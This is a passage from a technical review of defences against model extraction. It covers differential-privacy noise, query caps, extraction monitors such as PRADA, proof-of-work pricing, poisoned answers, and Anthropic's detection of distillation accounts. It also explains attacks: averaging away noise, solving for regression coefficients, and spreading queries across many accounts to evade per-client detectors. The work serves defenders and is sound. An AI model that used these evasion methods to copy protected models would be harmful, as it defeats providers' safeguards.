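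Other defences adapt the noise to the query and keep no record of the customer. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to a classifier's scores, with a variance that depends on how sensitive the query is, and then recalculates the probabilities. This takes one draw of noise and one short calculation per answer. The method is meant to stop an attacker from finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the variance depends only on the query, every repeat of that query gets noise of the same size, and the average of the answers converges as it would under a constant budget.

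Zhao's survey describes two more defences that adapt to the query, though neither rations a privacy budget. Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation returns wrong predictions for inputs unlike the model's training data, on the assumption that only attackers send such inputs. ModelGuard, by Tang and colleagues, adjusts the distortion of each answer to minimise the information it leaks while keeping it useful.

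Some theory supports the idea that the pattern of the noise matters as well as its amount. *Model Privacy* (2025) compares defences that add the same mean squared error, U, to customers' answers, and concludes that an effective defence has to fit its distortions to the queries and to the attacker's learning method. One of its baselines adds the same constant, √U or −√U, to every answer. Suppose U is 0.01 and the model is a linear regression with ten coefficients. If the service shifts every answer by 0.1, the copy has the same shift, and its mean squared error is 0.01 no matter how many queries the attacker sends. If the service instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, customers get the same mean squared error as before, but a copy fitted to 1,000 varied queries has an error of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the error under the constant shift.

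The constant shift is still a weak defence, because it leaves all the weights exposed and the copy as good as the service. But the comparison does support the complaint against independent noise. *Model Privacy* also assumes in this analysis that honest customers and attackers draw their queries from the same distribution, so its defences can't rely on attackers' queries looking different.

Adaptive privacy budgets are still more of a proposal than an established method. In December 2025, *AlignDP* listed budgets that change with the pattern of queries or the sensitivity of their content among its most promising directions for future research.

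Some recent work has gone back to fixed noise. Caliber, which Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026, adds independent Gaussian noise with a constant variance and isn't designed to withstand repeated queries. It divides the variance by the square of the typical gap between a model's two highest scores, then fits a curve that links this ratio to the noise's effect on usefulness. Across more than 30 combinations of models and datasets, the fitted curves were off by 0.6–1.4% on average. A provider can thus choose the noise knowing how much accuracy customers will lose and how many queries an attacker will need. The rule of Yan's team offers no comparable figure for the attacker's queries.

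*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (October 2026) returns to linear models, but here the customer never sees a prediction. The service predicts quantities with a linear regression, feeds them into an optimisation problem and gives the customer only the best decision. In one experiment, the regression predicts how likely users are to click on short videos, and the service returns the recommendations that make the best use of limited resources. Although the predictions were hidden, all three attack strategies in the paper reached a prediction loss near zero at the largest number of queries tested.

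The defence perturbs the decisions, so the provider incurs regret, the value lost by not returning the best decision. It made the extracted models less accurate even when the attacker had many queries. It weakened the attack that sought the most information about boundaries more than the others, the effect Zheng's team had hoped for with BDPL. The paper describes the result as "finite-budget mitigation", where the budget is the number of queries the attacker can make.

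## The case for limiting access instead of adding noise

The shrinking budget that Yan's team proposed stops attackers from averaging out the noise mainly because it runs out, whatever their monitor detects. A provider could get much the same effect by returning exact answers and controlling who may ask for them, how often and at what price. The argument for doing this is that adding fresh noise to each answer only increases the number of queries an attacker needs, without making extraction impossible, and it makes the answers less accurate for honest customers.

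The price follows from the σ/√r law. To estimate the answers to n + 1 inputs with a typical error of t, an attacker needs about (n + 1)σ²/t² queries. At a fee of c per query, the attack therefore costs

c · (n + 1) · σ²/t²

The provider can multiply this cost by a hundred either by making the noise ten times as large or by charging a hundred times as much per query. In the earlier example with two features and σ = 0.484, reaching an error of 0.01 took 7,044 queries and cost $0.70. Either change would raise that to about $70. But noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 would be too large for predictions that run from 0 to 2 to be useful, while a higher fee wouldn't affect their accuracy. At the higher fee, a lender with 1,000 applicants would pay $10 instead of $0.10. However, $70 won't deter a competitor who badly wants the model.

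Noise can't do without a limit on queries anyway, since every answer uses up some of the privacy budget.

### Query caps and rate limits

If a service returns exact answers, a query cap has to be very low to protect the model. The diabetes model that Tramèr's team extracted has eight features and nine coefficients. Suppose a clinic pays for its predictions and submits one patient after another. Each answer gives an equation in the coefficients, and patients' records vary enough that these equations will usually be independent. The clinic could then solve for the whole model after nine ordinary queries. To prevent this, the provider would have to cut the clinic off after eight patients, and those eight answers would already leave only one number undetermined.

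A cap therefore can't separate an attacker from a good customer of a small regression model, because they differ in what they do with the answers, which the provider doesn't see. Caps are more useful when extraction takes more queries. Returning only labels raises the number of queries needed to extract a linear classifier with 64 features from 65 to about 900, and extracting a small neural network with 2,225 coefficients took 11,125 queries even with full scores. A cap of 500 queries would hamper both attacks and still be enough for a customer with a few hundred cases.

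Rate limits, which restrict the number of answers per hour or day, offer little protection when the answers are exact. At 100 answers a day, an attacker could extract the mushroom model's 113 coefficients in two days. Rate limits are far more effective when combined with noise. At the same rate, the averaging attack with 7,044 queries would take 70 days, and the more precise version with 704,166 queries would take 19 years. If the provider retrained the model every few months, the slower attack would never finish, because the coefficients would keep changing.

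### Watching for extraction

A provider can also leave honest customers uncapped and intervene only when someone's queries look like extraction. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes an early monitor for machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The monitor estimates what percentage of the model each customer has learned, called the "extraction status", and warns the model's owner when this passes a threshold. It was designed for decision trees, which use a series of questions to sort each input into one of many labeled end points, called leaves.

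The team calculate the status in two ways, the first of which uses entropy. The monitor trains its own tree on the customer's queries and answers, then measures how well this tree sorts validation records from the owner. Suppose half of these records are "yes" and half are "no", which gives an entropy of 1 bit, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. If the customer's tree divides them into two equal leaves, one 80% "yes" and the other 80% "no", the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits. The gain is then 0.28 bits, which is 28% of the owner's gain, so the status is 28%. An owner who took this for an extraction rate would badly underestimate the copy, which already gives the right label for 80% of the records.

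The second way measures coverage. For every leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor stores the smallest box containing all the customer's queries that ended there. For each class, it adds up the volumes of the boxes and compares the total with the volume the class occupies in the tree, giving common classes more weight. If a leaf covers the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), queries at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) span a box of 0.8 by 0.8, which counts as 64% of the leaf. The monitor stores only a minimum and a maximum per feature, but the method doesn't work for categorical features, which have no volume.

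Kesarwani's team set linear and logistic regression aside because a customer can extract them with a fixed number of queries, roughly one per feature. A monitor for these models could simply count the linearly independent inputs a customer has sent and divide by d + 1. If the service returns exact answers, the result is the fraction of the system of equations that the customer could solve. It would reach 100% for our clinic at about the ninth patient, and for almost every other customer soon after they signed up. The provider couldn't act on these warnings without losing its customers, even though they would all be correct.

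*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) instead examines how a customer's queries relate to each other. Its detector, designed for neural networks, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one with the same predicted class. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attack programs often create queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces spikes in the distribution of distances. The detector uses a standard statistical test, Shapiro-Wilk, to score the fit to a bell curve between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

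On a model that reads handwritten digits, the detector caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. But it needs about 100 queries before it can start. Four of the six yes-or-no models that Tramèr's team extracted have 11 coefficients or fewer, so an attacker would finish extracting them long before the detector started.

### False alarms and groups of accounts

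A detector's false alarm rate depends on how honest customers use the service. On a model that recognises traffic signs, the detector in *PRADA* raised no false alarms at one threshold and had a false alarm rate of 0.6% at a stricter one. The rate is the share of 50-query blocks that set off at least one alarm, so 0.6% means about one false alarm for every 8,300 honest queries. Neither threshold caught all four attacks. An even stricter one did, but it also set off many alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sends a series of pictures of the same sign as it approaches. *PRADA* concludes that the detector may not be reliable enough for every service.

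They also criticise coverage monitors because a legitimate customer may well explore a large part of the input space, and they point out that nobody had measured how often this causes a false alarm. Their own detector has also become less effective. *D-ADD* (2025), a later defence, tested it on newer attacks that aim to copy a model's behaviour and found only a subtle gap between the scores of honest and malicious queries.

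Several accounts that work together are even harder to detect. Juuti's team concede that their detector examines one client at a time and fails if an attack is spread over enough clients. Kesarwani's team calculate a joint status for groups. In one simulation, ten customers attacked the same model at once. After 1,000 queries from each, the status was 28% for a single customer, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five.

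The monitor can't check every possible group, because 1,000 customers can form more than eight trillion groups of five. Instead, it builds one group by repeatedly adding the customer who raises the joint status most, which takes fewer than 5,000 calculations. A high joint status doesn't show that the customers are working together, since five honest firms in different lines of business could also cover much of the input space between them.

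### Charging in computing time

An owner who knows the extraction status could also use it to set the price of further queries, as Kesarwani and colleagues suggest. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar scheme that requires computing time instead of money. The service releases exact predictions, but only after the customer's computer solves a puzzle. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more than an honest customer's would.

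The puzzle is a version of Hashcash, an algorithm that Bitcoin also uses. It relies on a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed number of bits. The service sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer searches for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. The search takes 2^k tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the service can check a solution with a single calculation.

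Differential privacy sets the difficulty:

1. The provider trains many "teacher" models on its data, 250 of them for the handwritten digits, and has them vote on the label of each query.
2. A method called PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) converts the votes into a privacy cost. This is low when the teachers agree and high when they are split.
3. The service adds up the customer's costs and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest customer after the same number of queries.
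4. The difference x sets the target time for the next puzzle, a^x with a = 1.0075, and a fitted line converts this time into a number of zeros.

With this value of a, the time doubles for every 93 units of difference. The table shows the results for the digits model. Its last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Queries | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
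|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, from an honest customer | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 83.9 s | 98.4% |
| Unrelated photographs, from an attacker | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Digits, from an attacker | 8,000 | 58.9 s | 67.1 s | 99.5% |

The attacker with unrelated photographs waited almost six hours instead of just over a minute. The honest customer waited 14% longer, but so did the attacker with suitable digits, who made the best copy of the three. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. The puzzles added 23% to the honest customer's time and 24% to the time of the attacker with suitable pictures, while the attacker with unsuitable pictures took 161 times as long.

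The formula as published can't have produced these times. The final total for the unrelated photographs was 2,725 units higher than for the honest queries. If a^x is in seconds, the last puzzle alone would have taken about 22 years, so the experiments must have used a smaller scale or capped the difficulty.

The puzzles would do little to protect a regression model, because an attacker can extract it using the records of ordinary patients and would face the same delay as an honest user. That delay was about a millisecond per query on the digits model, which would add a tenth of a second to the 113 queries needed to extract the mushroom model. Even at about two seconds per query, the delay for unrelated photographs, the extraction would take only four minutes. If the answers were noisy and the attacker had to send 704,166 queries, a delay of about two seconds per query would add up to 17 days.

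The service also has to identify which queries come from the same customer. For attackers with several accounts, Dziedzic's team proposed pricing each query separately instead of keeping a running total, but left this for future work.

### Answers designed to spoil a copy

Some recent defences do change the answers, but they calculate the change instead of drawing it at random. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, track how much of the region around typical training examples a customer's queries have covered. When the share for a class passes a threshold, the service starts returning false probabilities that make a copy worse as it trains. (For queries outside the region, it distorts the probabilities from the start but keeps the label.)

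The false probabilities rest on a simple piece of algebra. Let p be the service's probability for a class and q the copy's. In each training step, the attacker's program adjusts the copy's score for the class in proportion to p − q, which brings q closer to p. If the service returns

2q − p

in place of p, the adjustment is proportional to (2q − p) − q = q − p, exactly the reverse. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the service returns 0.3, and the copy moves down from 0.6 when it should move up. The service can't see the attacker's copy, so it estimates q with models that the provider has trained on parts of its own data. When the formula gives an impossible value, such as −0.1, the service returns the valid probabilities that come closest in direction.

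On CIFAR-10, a copy trained directly on these answers was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 87.4% without a defence. Attackers who first tried to reconstruct the true probabilities did much better, and their best copy reached 84.2%. The service's own accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.0%. Chen's team also tested a defence that adds noise by a differentially private mechanism. The best copy made against that defence reached 86.4%, and the service lost no accuracy. Against the best attack, calculated answers kept the copy's accuracy only about two points lower than privacy noise did, and they reduced the service's accuracy by 2.7 points.

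Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the number of exact answers that a provider can afford in the region before the false ones begin:

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Here ε is the error rate that the provider wants the copy to have, not a privacy budget, and δ is a probability of failure. For an error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05, the formula allows 184 exact answers, although 113 determine the mushroom model completely. The formula comes from learning theory, where bounds of this kind state how many examples are enough but don't show that fewer would be too few.

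Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, object that most defences expect attackers to send unusual inputs, which is less and less realistic now that attackers can collect large and relevant datasets. Their own defence treats all customers alike and replaces the model. The provider trains a substitute against a simulated attacker, who keeps retraining a copy of it. The substitute's training minimises

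(its difference from the original on ordinary inputs) − λ · (its difference from the copy on altered inputs)

where λ sets how much protection counts. The provider trains three substitutes with different network designs and returns the average of their probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of a copy made with 20 million queries from 87.4% to 40.7%. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging several models tends to improve predictions. Copies made from labels alone lost less accuracy, falling from 84.7% to 71.0%.

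None of the five papers on these monitors, puzzles and altered answers tested its defence on a linear or logistic regression. Kesarwani's used decision trees, and the other four used neural networks that classify images. MISLEADER's averaging would not protect a linear regression. The average of three linear regressions is itself a linear regression, so n + 1 queries would still recover everything the service sells.

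### Terms, accounts and detection in practice

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude language models, limits access by contract, by account and by detection. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, and that its commercial terms forbid using the service to build a competing product. The policy names distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A provider of regression models could write the same clause into its contracts. Unlike a query cap, the clause restricts what customers do with the answers they receive, but the provider still has to detect violations.

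Anthropic also enforces these rules. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's newest methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. A 99% cut is a serious obstacle for someone who needs millions of answers, but it would hardly matter to someone who needs 113.

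The dispute behind these measures concerns Chinese companies. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account cap would have had to be very tight to stop them. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory making similar accusations against six companies, including those three. Anthropic and the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use on this scale without the developer's permission.

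Detection may also flag customers who aren't copying anything. Cornelißen describes an anonymous Hacker News post from November 2026 in which a user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user wrote that the company doesn't train models, and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which rerun whenever the company changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation. The user published no evidence, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. But the explanation is believable, because a company that reruns its tests may send the same questions many times, just as a query-flooding attacker does.

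## Whether a guarantee about training records protects the coefficients

Contracts, query caps and detectors target copying directly, whereas differential privacy limits how much any single training record can change what a service returns. Someone extracting a model wants its coefficients, which depend on all the records together. Demelius and colleagues list extraction among the threats that differential privacy was not originally designed to counter.

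*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) uses a dataset of smokers and non-smokers to illustrate the gap between protecting individual records and protecting facts about the whole dataset. Suppose a hospital publishes the share of smokers among 10,000 patients, with Laplace noise for ε = 0.5. One patient can change the share by 0.01 percentage points, so the published figure lies within 0.06 points of the truth 95% of the time, yet it reveals almost nothing about whether a given patient smokes. The weight on income in a lender's model is also a fact about the whole dataset that no single record determines.

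The guarantee does extend to larger changes, but it weakens quickly. If two datasets differ in k records, a budget of ε for one record becomes kε for the pair. If two lenders each train a model on 10,000 borrowers, with none in common, then at ε = 1 the guarantee allows an answer to be up to e^10,000 times as likely under one model as under the other. To bring that factor down to e, the provider would have to set ε to 0.0001. The service would then give nearly the same answers whatever data it was trained on, so customers would have no reason to pay for them.

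Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they did not expect differential privacy for training records to prevent extraction, because "DP is not defined to do so". Their example is a training program that discards its data and sets every coefficient to zero. The program is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but an equation-solving attack recovers the zeros. The same can be true of a useful model. If a credit expert chooses the weights 2 and −1 and the intercept 0.5 from experience, without consulting any records, ε is again 0 and three queries recover the model.

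### A private model is safe to publish

When the provider adds noise during training, the training records stay protected no matter how many queries it answers, as van der Maaten (2020) notes in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*. Dwork and Feldman (2018) note in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* that the records stay protected even from someone with a complete description of the model.

A provider could train a model at ε = 1 and post the coefficients on its website without breaking the privacy guarantee it made to the people in the data. A customer who extracts the same coefficients learns only what the website would have shown, so extraction doesn't break the guarantee either. The published model is a counterexample showing that record privacy alone can't guarantee that the coefficients stay hidden.

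Private training reduces the harm that can follow extraction. Tramèr's team recovered recognisable training images from a kernel logistic regression model, and an attacker who extracts a privately trained model should learn much less about any one record. This helps protect the patients in a clinic's data, but it doesn't help the clinic stop attackers from copying its model.

Providers who want to protect their training records have good reason to choose private training. van der Maaten compares three ways of adding noise during training with two ways of adding it to predictions, using linear models that read handwritten digits. The better prediction method trained 256 models on separate parts of the data and had them vote. With a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0, it beat private training when it had to give only a few answers. But the budget had to cover every answer, and one of the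 training methods overtook it at about 80 answers. With δ = 0.00001, two of the training methods did at least as well as voting for any number of answers. The other prediction method, which added noise directly to the model's scores, did badly throughout. The best protection for the records thus often leaves a service that returns exact answers from a fixed model, which is the easiest kind to extract from.

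Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, tested how such noise affects an extraction attack. Their attack copies logistic regressions, decision trees and other simple models, using labels together with the explanations that some services supply, such as the range of each feature that supports the prediction. They added Laplace noise to the training data with ε between 1 and ln 3 (about 1.1), which had no significant effect on the decision boundaries and did not hinder the attack. This is the result Tramèr's team had predicted, although the range of ε is so narrow that the test covers roughly one noise level.

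They then added the noise to the explanations instead. At ε = 1, the copies became more similar to the target, because the shifted ranges led the attacker to try more varied inputs. Much smaller values of ε could stop the attack, but they produced mathematically impossible ranges and harmed the explanations more than the extraction.

### More records, less noise

How far one record can move a model depends on how many others there are. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves this for regularised models, whose training adds a penalty for large weights to the average error. (Without such a penalty, the sensitivity of √3 that Li's team used fails.) Write N for the number of records and Λ for the strength of the penalty. Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and that the slope of the error function never exceeds 1, as in logistic regression. Replacing one record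 then moves the list of weights by a distance of at most

2/(NΛ)

Replacing one record changes the slope of the training objective by at most 2/N, because each record counts for one part in N. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least Λ in every direction, so its lowest point can move by at most the change in slope divided by Λ.

In this example, Λ = 0.01 and the trained weights are 1 and −1, with no intercept. The table shows how much noise the Gaussian mechanism would add to each weight before the provider published it, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

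| Training records | Most that one record can move the weights | Noise on each weight (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.097 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.0097 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00097 |

With 1,000 records, the noise is as large as the weights, but with a million it changes them only in the third decimal place. Noise on the answers shrinks in the same way, since the log-odds for an input of length 1 or less can't move further than the weights do. Models trained on the most data therefore have the least noise to hinder an extractor, and they are presumably the ones most worth stealing.

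This depends on the provider keeping Λ fixed. If the provider weakens the penalty as the data grow, say from 0.01 with 1,000 records to 0.00001 with a million, NΛ stays the same and so does the noise.

### Hiding one model among others

Tramèr and colleagues thought it more appropriate to apply differential privacy to the model's parameters than to its training records, so that a query would not let an attacker distinguish between closely neighbouring models. They left open how this would work and what privacy budgets it would require.

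The strictest version would treat any two models as neighbours. Suppose that two possible models give opposite labels to some input, and that the service returns the correct label with probability p whichever of them it holds. A "yes" then has probability p under one model and 1 − p under the other, so the guarantee requires

p ≤ e^ε(1 − p)

and p can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. Randomised response already reaches the limit, so no cleverer mechanism can beat it. The limit also applies to a single answer. If the provider divides a total budget of 1 equally among 100 answers, each is correct 50.25% of the time.

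Numerical answers have the same problem. If each weight could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the answer to the query (1, 0) could be too, so the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 14. This guarantee conflicts with what customers pay for, because it requires answers that hardly depend on the model.

The milder version that Tramèr's team had in mind needs less noise. Suppose two models count as neighbours if their answers never differ by more than 0.1. Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1 then gives ε = 1 for one answer, and many customers could tolerate that much noise. But if two models' answers differ by 1, a noisy answer can be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under one model as under the other, so one answer is usually enough to tell them apart. The noise hides only finer differences, and repeating a query reveals those too, since the average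 of 100 answers has an error of about 0.014. BDPL's separate definition of privacy doesn't prevent this, because it compares two queries to one model instead of two models.

### Adding up 7,044 answers

Most of the disputed defences add noise to the answers. In the earlier averaging example, 7,044 answers at ε = 1 each used a total privacy budget of 7,044 under basic composition. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) points out that for some mechanisms the total cannot be smaller unless δ increases.

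If δ may rise a little, advanced composition can give a smaller total. It relies on the fact that the privacy losses of separate answers vary and partly cancel. In the form that Chao Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, uses, k answers with a budget of ε each have a total budget of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

where δ′ is the extra allowance for failure. An older form, which appears in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), has kε(e^ε − 1) as its second term. The table applies both to 7,044 answers, with δ′ = 0.000001.

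| Budget per answer | Plain sum | Advanced, older form | Advanced, tighter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,044 | 12,545 | 3,696 |
| 0.1 | 704 | 118 | 79 |
| 0.01 | 70 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

Advanced composition helps a great deal when the budget per answer is small. At ε = 1, the older form gives a larger total than plain addition, and the tighter one only about halves the sum. With a total of 3,696, changing one training record could make a set of answers e^3,696 times as likely, a factor with about 1,600 digits. The ordinary allowances for failure also add up, and at 0.00001 per answer they total 0.07. The usual advice is to keep this total well below one divided by the number of records.

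These formulas cover every possible mechanism, but the example used Gaussian noise, which allows an exact calculation. The 7,044 answers together reveal at most as much about a record as one answer with √7,044 ≈ 84 times the sensitivity. The total ε is then about 223 at δ = 0.00001, far below 3,696. But e^223 still has 97 digits, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

A more careful provider would fix the total at 1, which is a respectable guarantee for the records, and add enough noise to each answer to stay within it. For Gaussian noise, σ then grows with the square root of the number of answers. Averaging reduces the error by the same square root, so the two effects cancel. For the model with 100,000 training records in the table of weights, the service needs noise with σ = 0.81 to give 7,044 answers within this total. An attacker who sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) 3,522 times each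 still recovers both weights with a typical error of 0.014, or about 1.4%. The error would be the same if the provider had planned for 100 answers or a million, as long as the attacker used them all.

### Private prediction

Dwork and Feldman call a prediction service private if the entire exchange of queries and answers satisfies differential privacy for the training records. This must hold however someone chooses the queries, even if they base them on earlier answers, so it also holds during an extraction attack. But the definition doesn't limit what the answers reveal about the model, so a privately trained regression can return exact answers to any number of queries and still satisfy it.

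Their basic method splits the records among several ordinary models and takes a randomised vote, so that one record can affect only one vote. They analysed the case of a single answer. For m answers, later methods needed about √m times as many training records as the model's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that equals d + 1 for a linear classifier with d features. The number of answers therefore grows at most with the square of the number of training records, as *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) notes. That is still more than enough for extraction. Ignoring constants, 50,000 records would support about 590,000 private labels from a classifier with 64 features, while Chandrasekaran's team extracted such a classifier with 900 exact labels, or with about 36,500 labels when 40% of them were wrong.

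Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, removed the limit on the number of queries. They note that if a service never changes its model, a customer with unlimited computing power can ask about every possible input and record the answers, so keeping the model behind an interface gains nothing. Changing the model doesn't help either if every version depends only on the original training records. To prove this, they use an extraction attack that sends random queries until every input has come up, then picks one of the recorded answers to each input at random. With probability at least three quarters, the resulting copy's error is at most eight times the limit that the service's own models meet. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the copy is as private as the answers were.

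Their own predictor therefore also learns from the queries. It trains many classifiers on separate parts of its data and answers by a private vote. At the end of each round, it relabels the queries and uses them as the training set for the next round. The guarantee covers the training records and the customers' queries, but not the model. It could hardly cover the model, because every version has to be accurate. If each version is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, any two agree on at least 98%, so a good copy of one version is also a good copy of the next.

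This method would hinder an extractor because the predictor halts after too many close votes, the only ones that incur substantial privacy loss. Votes are close near the decision boundary, where attacks on labels send most of their queries. A line search could therefore shut the service down for everyone, including honest customers.

*Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, by Chao Yan, a co-author of the 2023 paper, removes this obstacle. When a vote is close, the new predictor picks a label at random and from then on considers only classifiers that agree with it. For linear classifiers, only one consistent solution remains after a number of close votes roughly proportional to d, the number of features, and no later vote is close. The service can then privately answer an enormous number of adaptive queries, in effect from one fixed linear classifier. Neither predictor is near practical use, because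 both need too much data. By their formula, the predictor from Naor's team needs more than 88 billion labelled records to start. Yan's requirement grows with d^5.5, which is 8.6 billion for 64 features before constants and logarithms.

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) presents a method that works on real image classifiers. PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy limits the mutual information between the training data and the answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The method limits this to 2^−32 per answer, and the paper proves that the total is at most the sum of these limits, even if a customer chooses each query based on earlier answers. The mutual information for a million answers is therefore at most 0.00023. Someone who starts with even odds of guessing whether a given image was in the training set can then be right at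 most 51.08% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the answers were 87.79% accurate.

They then used 210,000 private labels on public images to train a second model, which they consider safe to publish. It was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the bound on correct guesses was 50.49%. A provider that trains and publishes such a model is in effect extracting its own service's model for the public, and this doesn't break the guarantee. A customer could train a model the same way, and the labels would cost $21 at Amazon's old price.

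### The limit on accurate answers

Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003, in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, that accurate answers to enough questions about a database reveal its contents. Suppose the database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of n people, and an attacker may ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1. Every answer is within E of the true count. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any database whose counts are all within E of the answers.

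This database must be nearly right. Among the people whose true bit is 1 but whose guessed bit is 0, the true count is the size of the group and the guessed count is zero. Both counts lie within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to the people with the opposite error, so the guess is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and answers accurate to within 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the bits right. Asking about every group takes 2^n questions, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that not many more than n random questions are enough when the errors are well below √n.

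In a linear regression, the attacker has much less to recover, d + 1 coefficients instead of n bits. If every answer is within E of the target model's output, an equation-solving attack that varies one feature at a time recovers the intercept to within E and each weight to within 2E. For the model with weights 1 and −1, three queries with E = 0.05 recover each weight to within 0.1. This holds whether the noise is fresh, stored or adaptive, as long as the answers stay that accurate.

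With many features, the errors in the weights could add up to a large error in a prediction. An attacker can prevent this by sending more inputs and choosing any linear model whose predictions are within E of all the answers. On those inputs, the copy's predictions differ from the target's by at most 2E, which is twice the service's maximum error.

### Noise without a theorem

A provider may still want to add noise because it raises the number of queries an attacker needs, whether or not a theorem covers the coefficients. Slowing the attack may be enough for that provider, and BDPL lowered extraction rates in its designers' tests.

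But ε is then a poor guide to how much the noise slows the attack. The averaging example had a sensitivity of 0.1 and ε = 1 per answer, which gave σ = 0.484. A service with a sensitivity of 0.002 would add the same noise at ε = 0.02. Its guarantee for the records is fifty times as strict, but an attacker needs the same 7,044 queries. A provider that wants to slow extraction should choose σ directly, based on how many queries it wants an attacker to need.

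*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a prediction-time defence without such a theorem. The defence adds noise to many copies of each query and returns the most common label, so nearby inputs tend to get the same answer. It is meant to hide details of individual inputs. Against an attack that reconstructs faces resembling those in the training data, it cut the success rate from 73% to 21% while the service stayed 98.4% accurate. Jin's team also tested it against an attack that copies a CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels. More noise made both the copy and the service less accurate, and they attribute at least part of the protection to the service's loss of accuracy. Against extraction, they recommend limiting queries, which a provider can combine with their defence.

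## Whether stored or changing noise withstands averaging

If a provider adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can easily remove it by query flooding, which means repeating a query and averaging the answers. To counter this, the provider can store each noisy answer and return the same one whenever the query is repeated, so that the attacker has nothing to average. Or it can change the amount of noise from one answer to the next, as the designers of the QPD attack recommend.

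### The missing store in the tests of BDPL

The version of BDPL that Zheng and colleagues published stores its answers and returns the same one whenever an input is repeated, so a majority vote over the repeats is no better than the first answer.

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention a store when they describe the BDPL they attacked. Yan's team report that the protection weakens as queries are repeated more often, which can happen only if each repeat gets a new flip. Both teams therefore probably attacked BDPL without its store. Demelius and colleagues interpret Yan's result the same way and present the shrinking privacy budget as an alternative to caching.

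Li's team dismisses blocking duplicate queries as impractical. Storing each answer and reusing it when the query is repeated is a milder measure that works against exact repetition. A customer who asks twice still gets an answer, and the provider doesn't have to decide who is an attacker. A single store for all customers also covers an attacker with several accounts.

### Averaging over distinct queries

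Stored noise has a weakness in *RAPPOR*, a method for collecting statistics from users who randomise their own answers. Each user keeps a permanent noisy answer for each true value and reuses it in later reports. This works well for a value that stays the same or alternates between two states, but *RAPPOR* (2014) warns about values such as a person's age in days. Because the true value rises by one each day, every report contains new noise, and anyone can subtract the number of days elapsed from each report and average the results.

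The answers of a linear model are related in the same way. Suppose an attacker sends N different inputs and each answer has independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Put the extended inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the answers in a list y. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared gap between predictions and answers:

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

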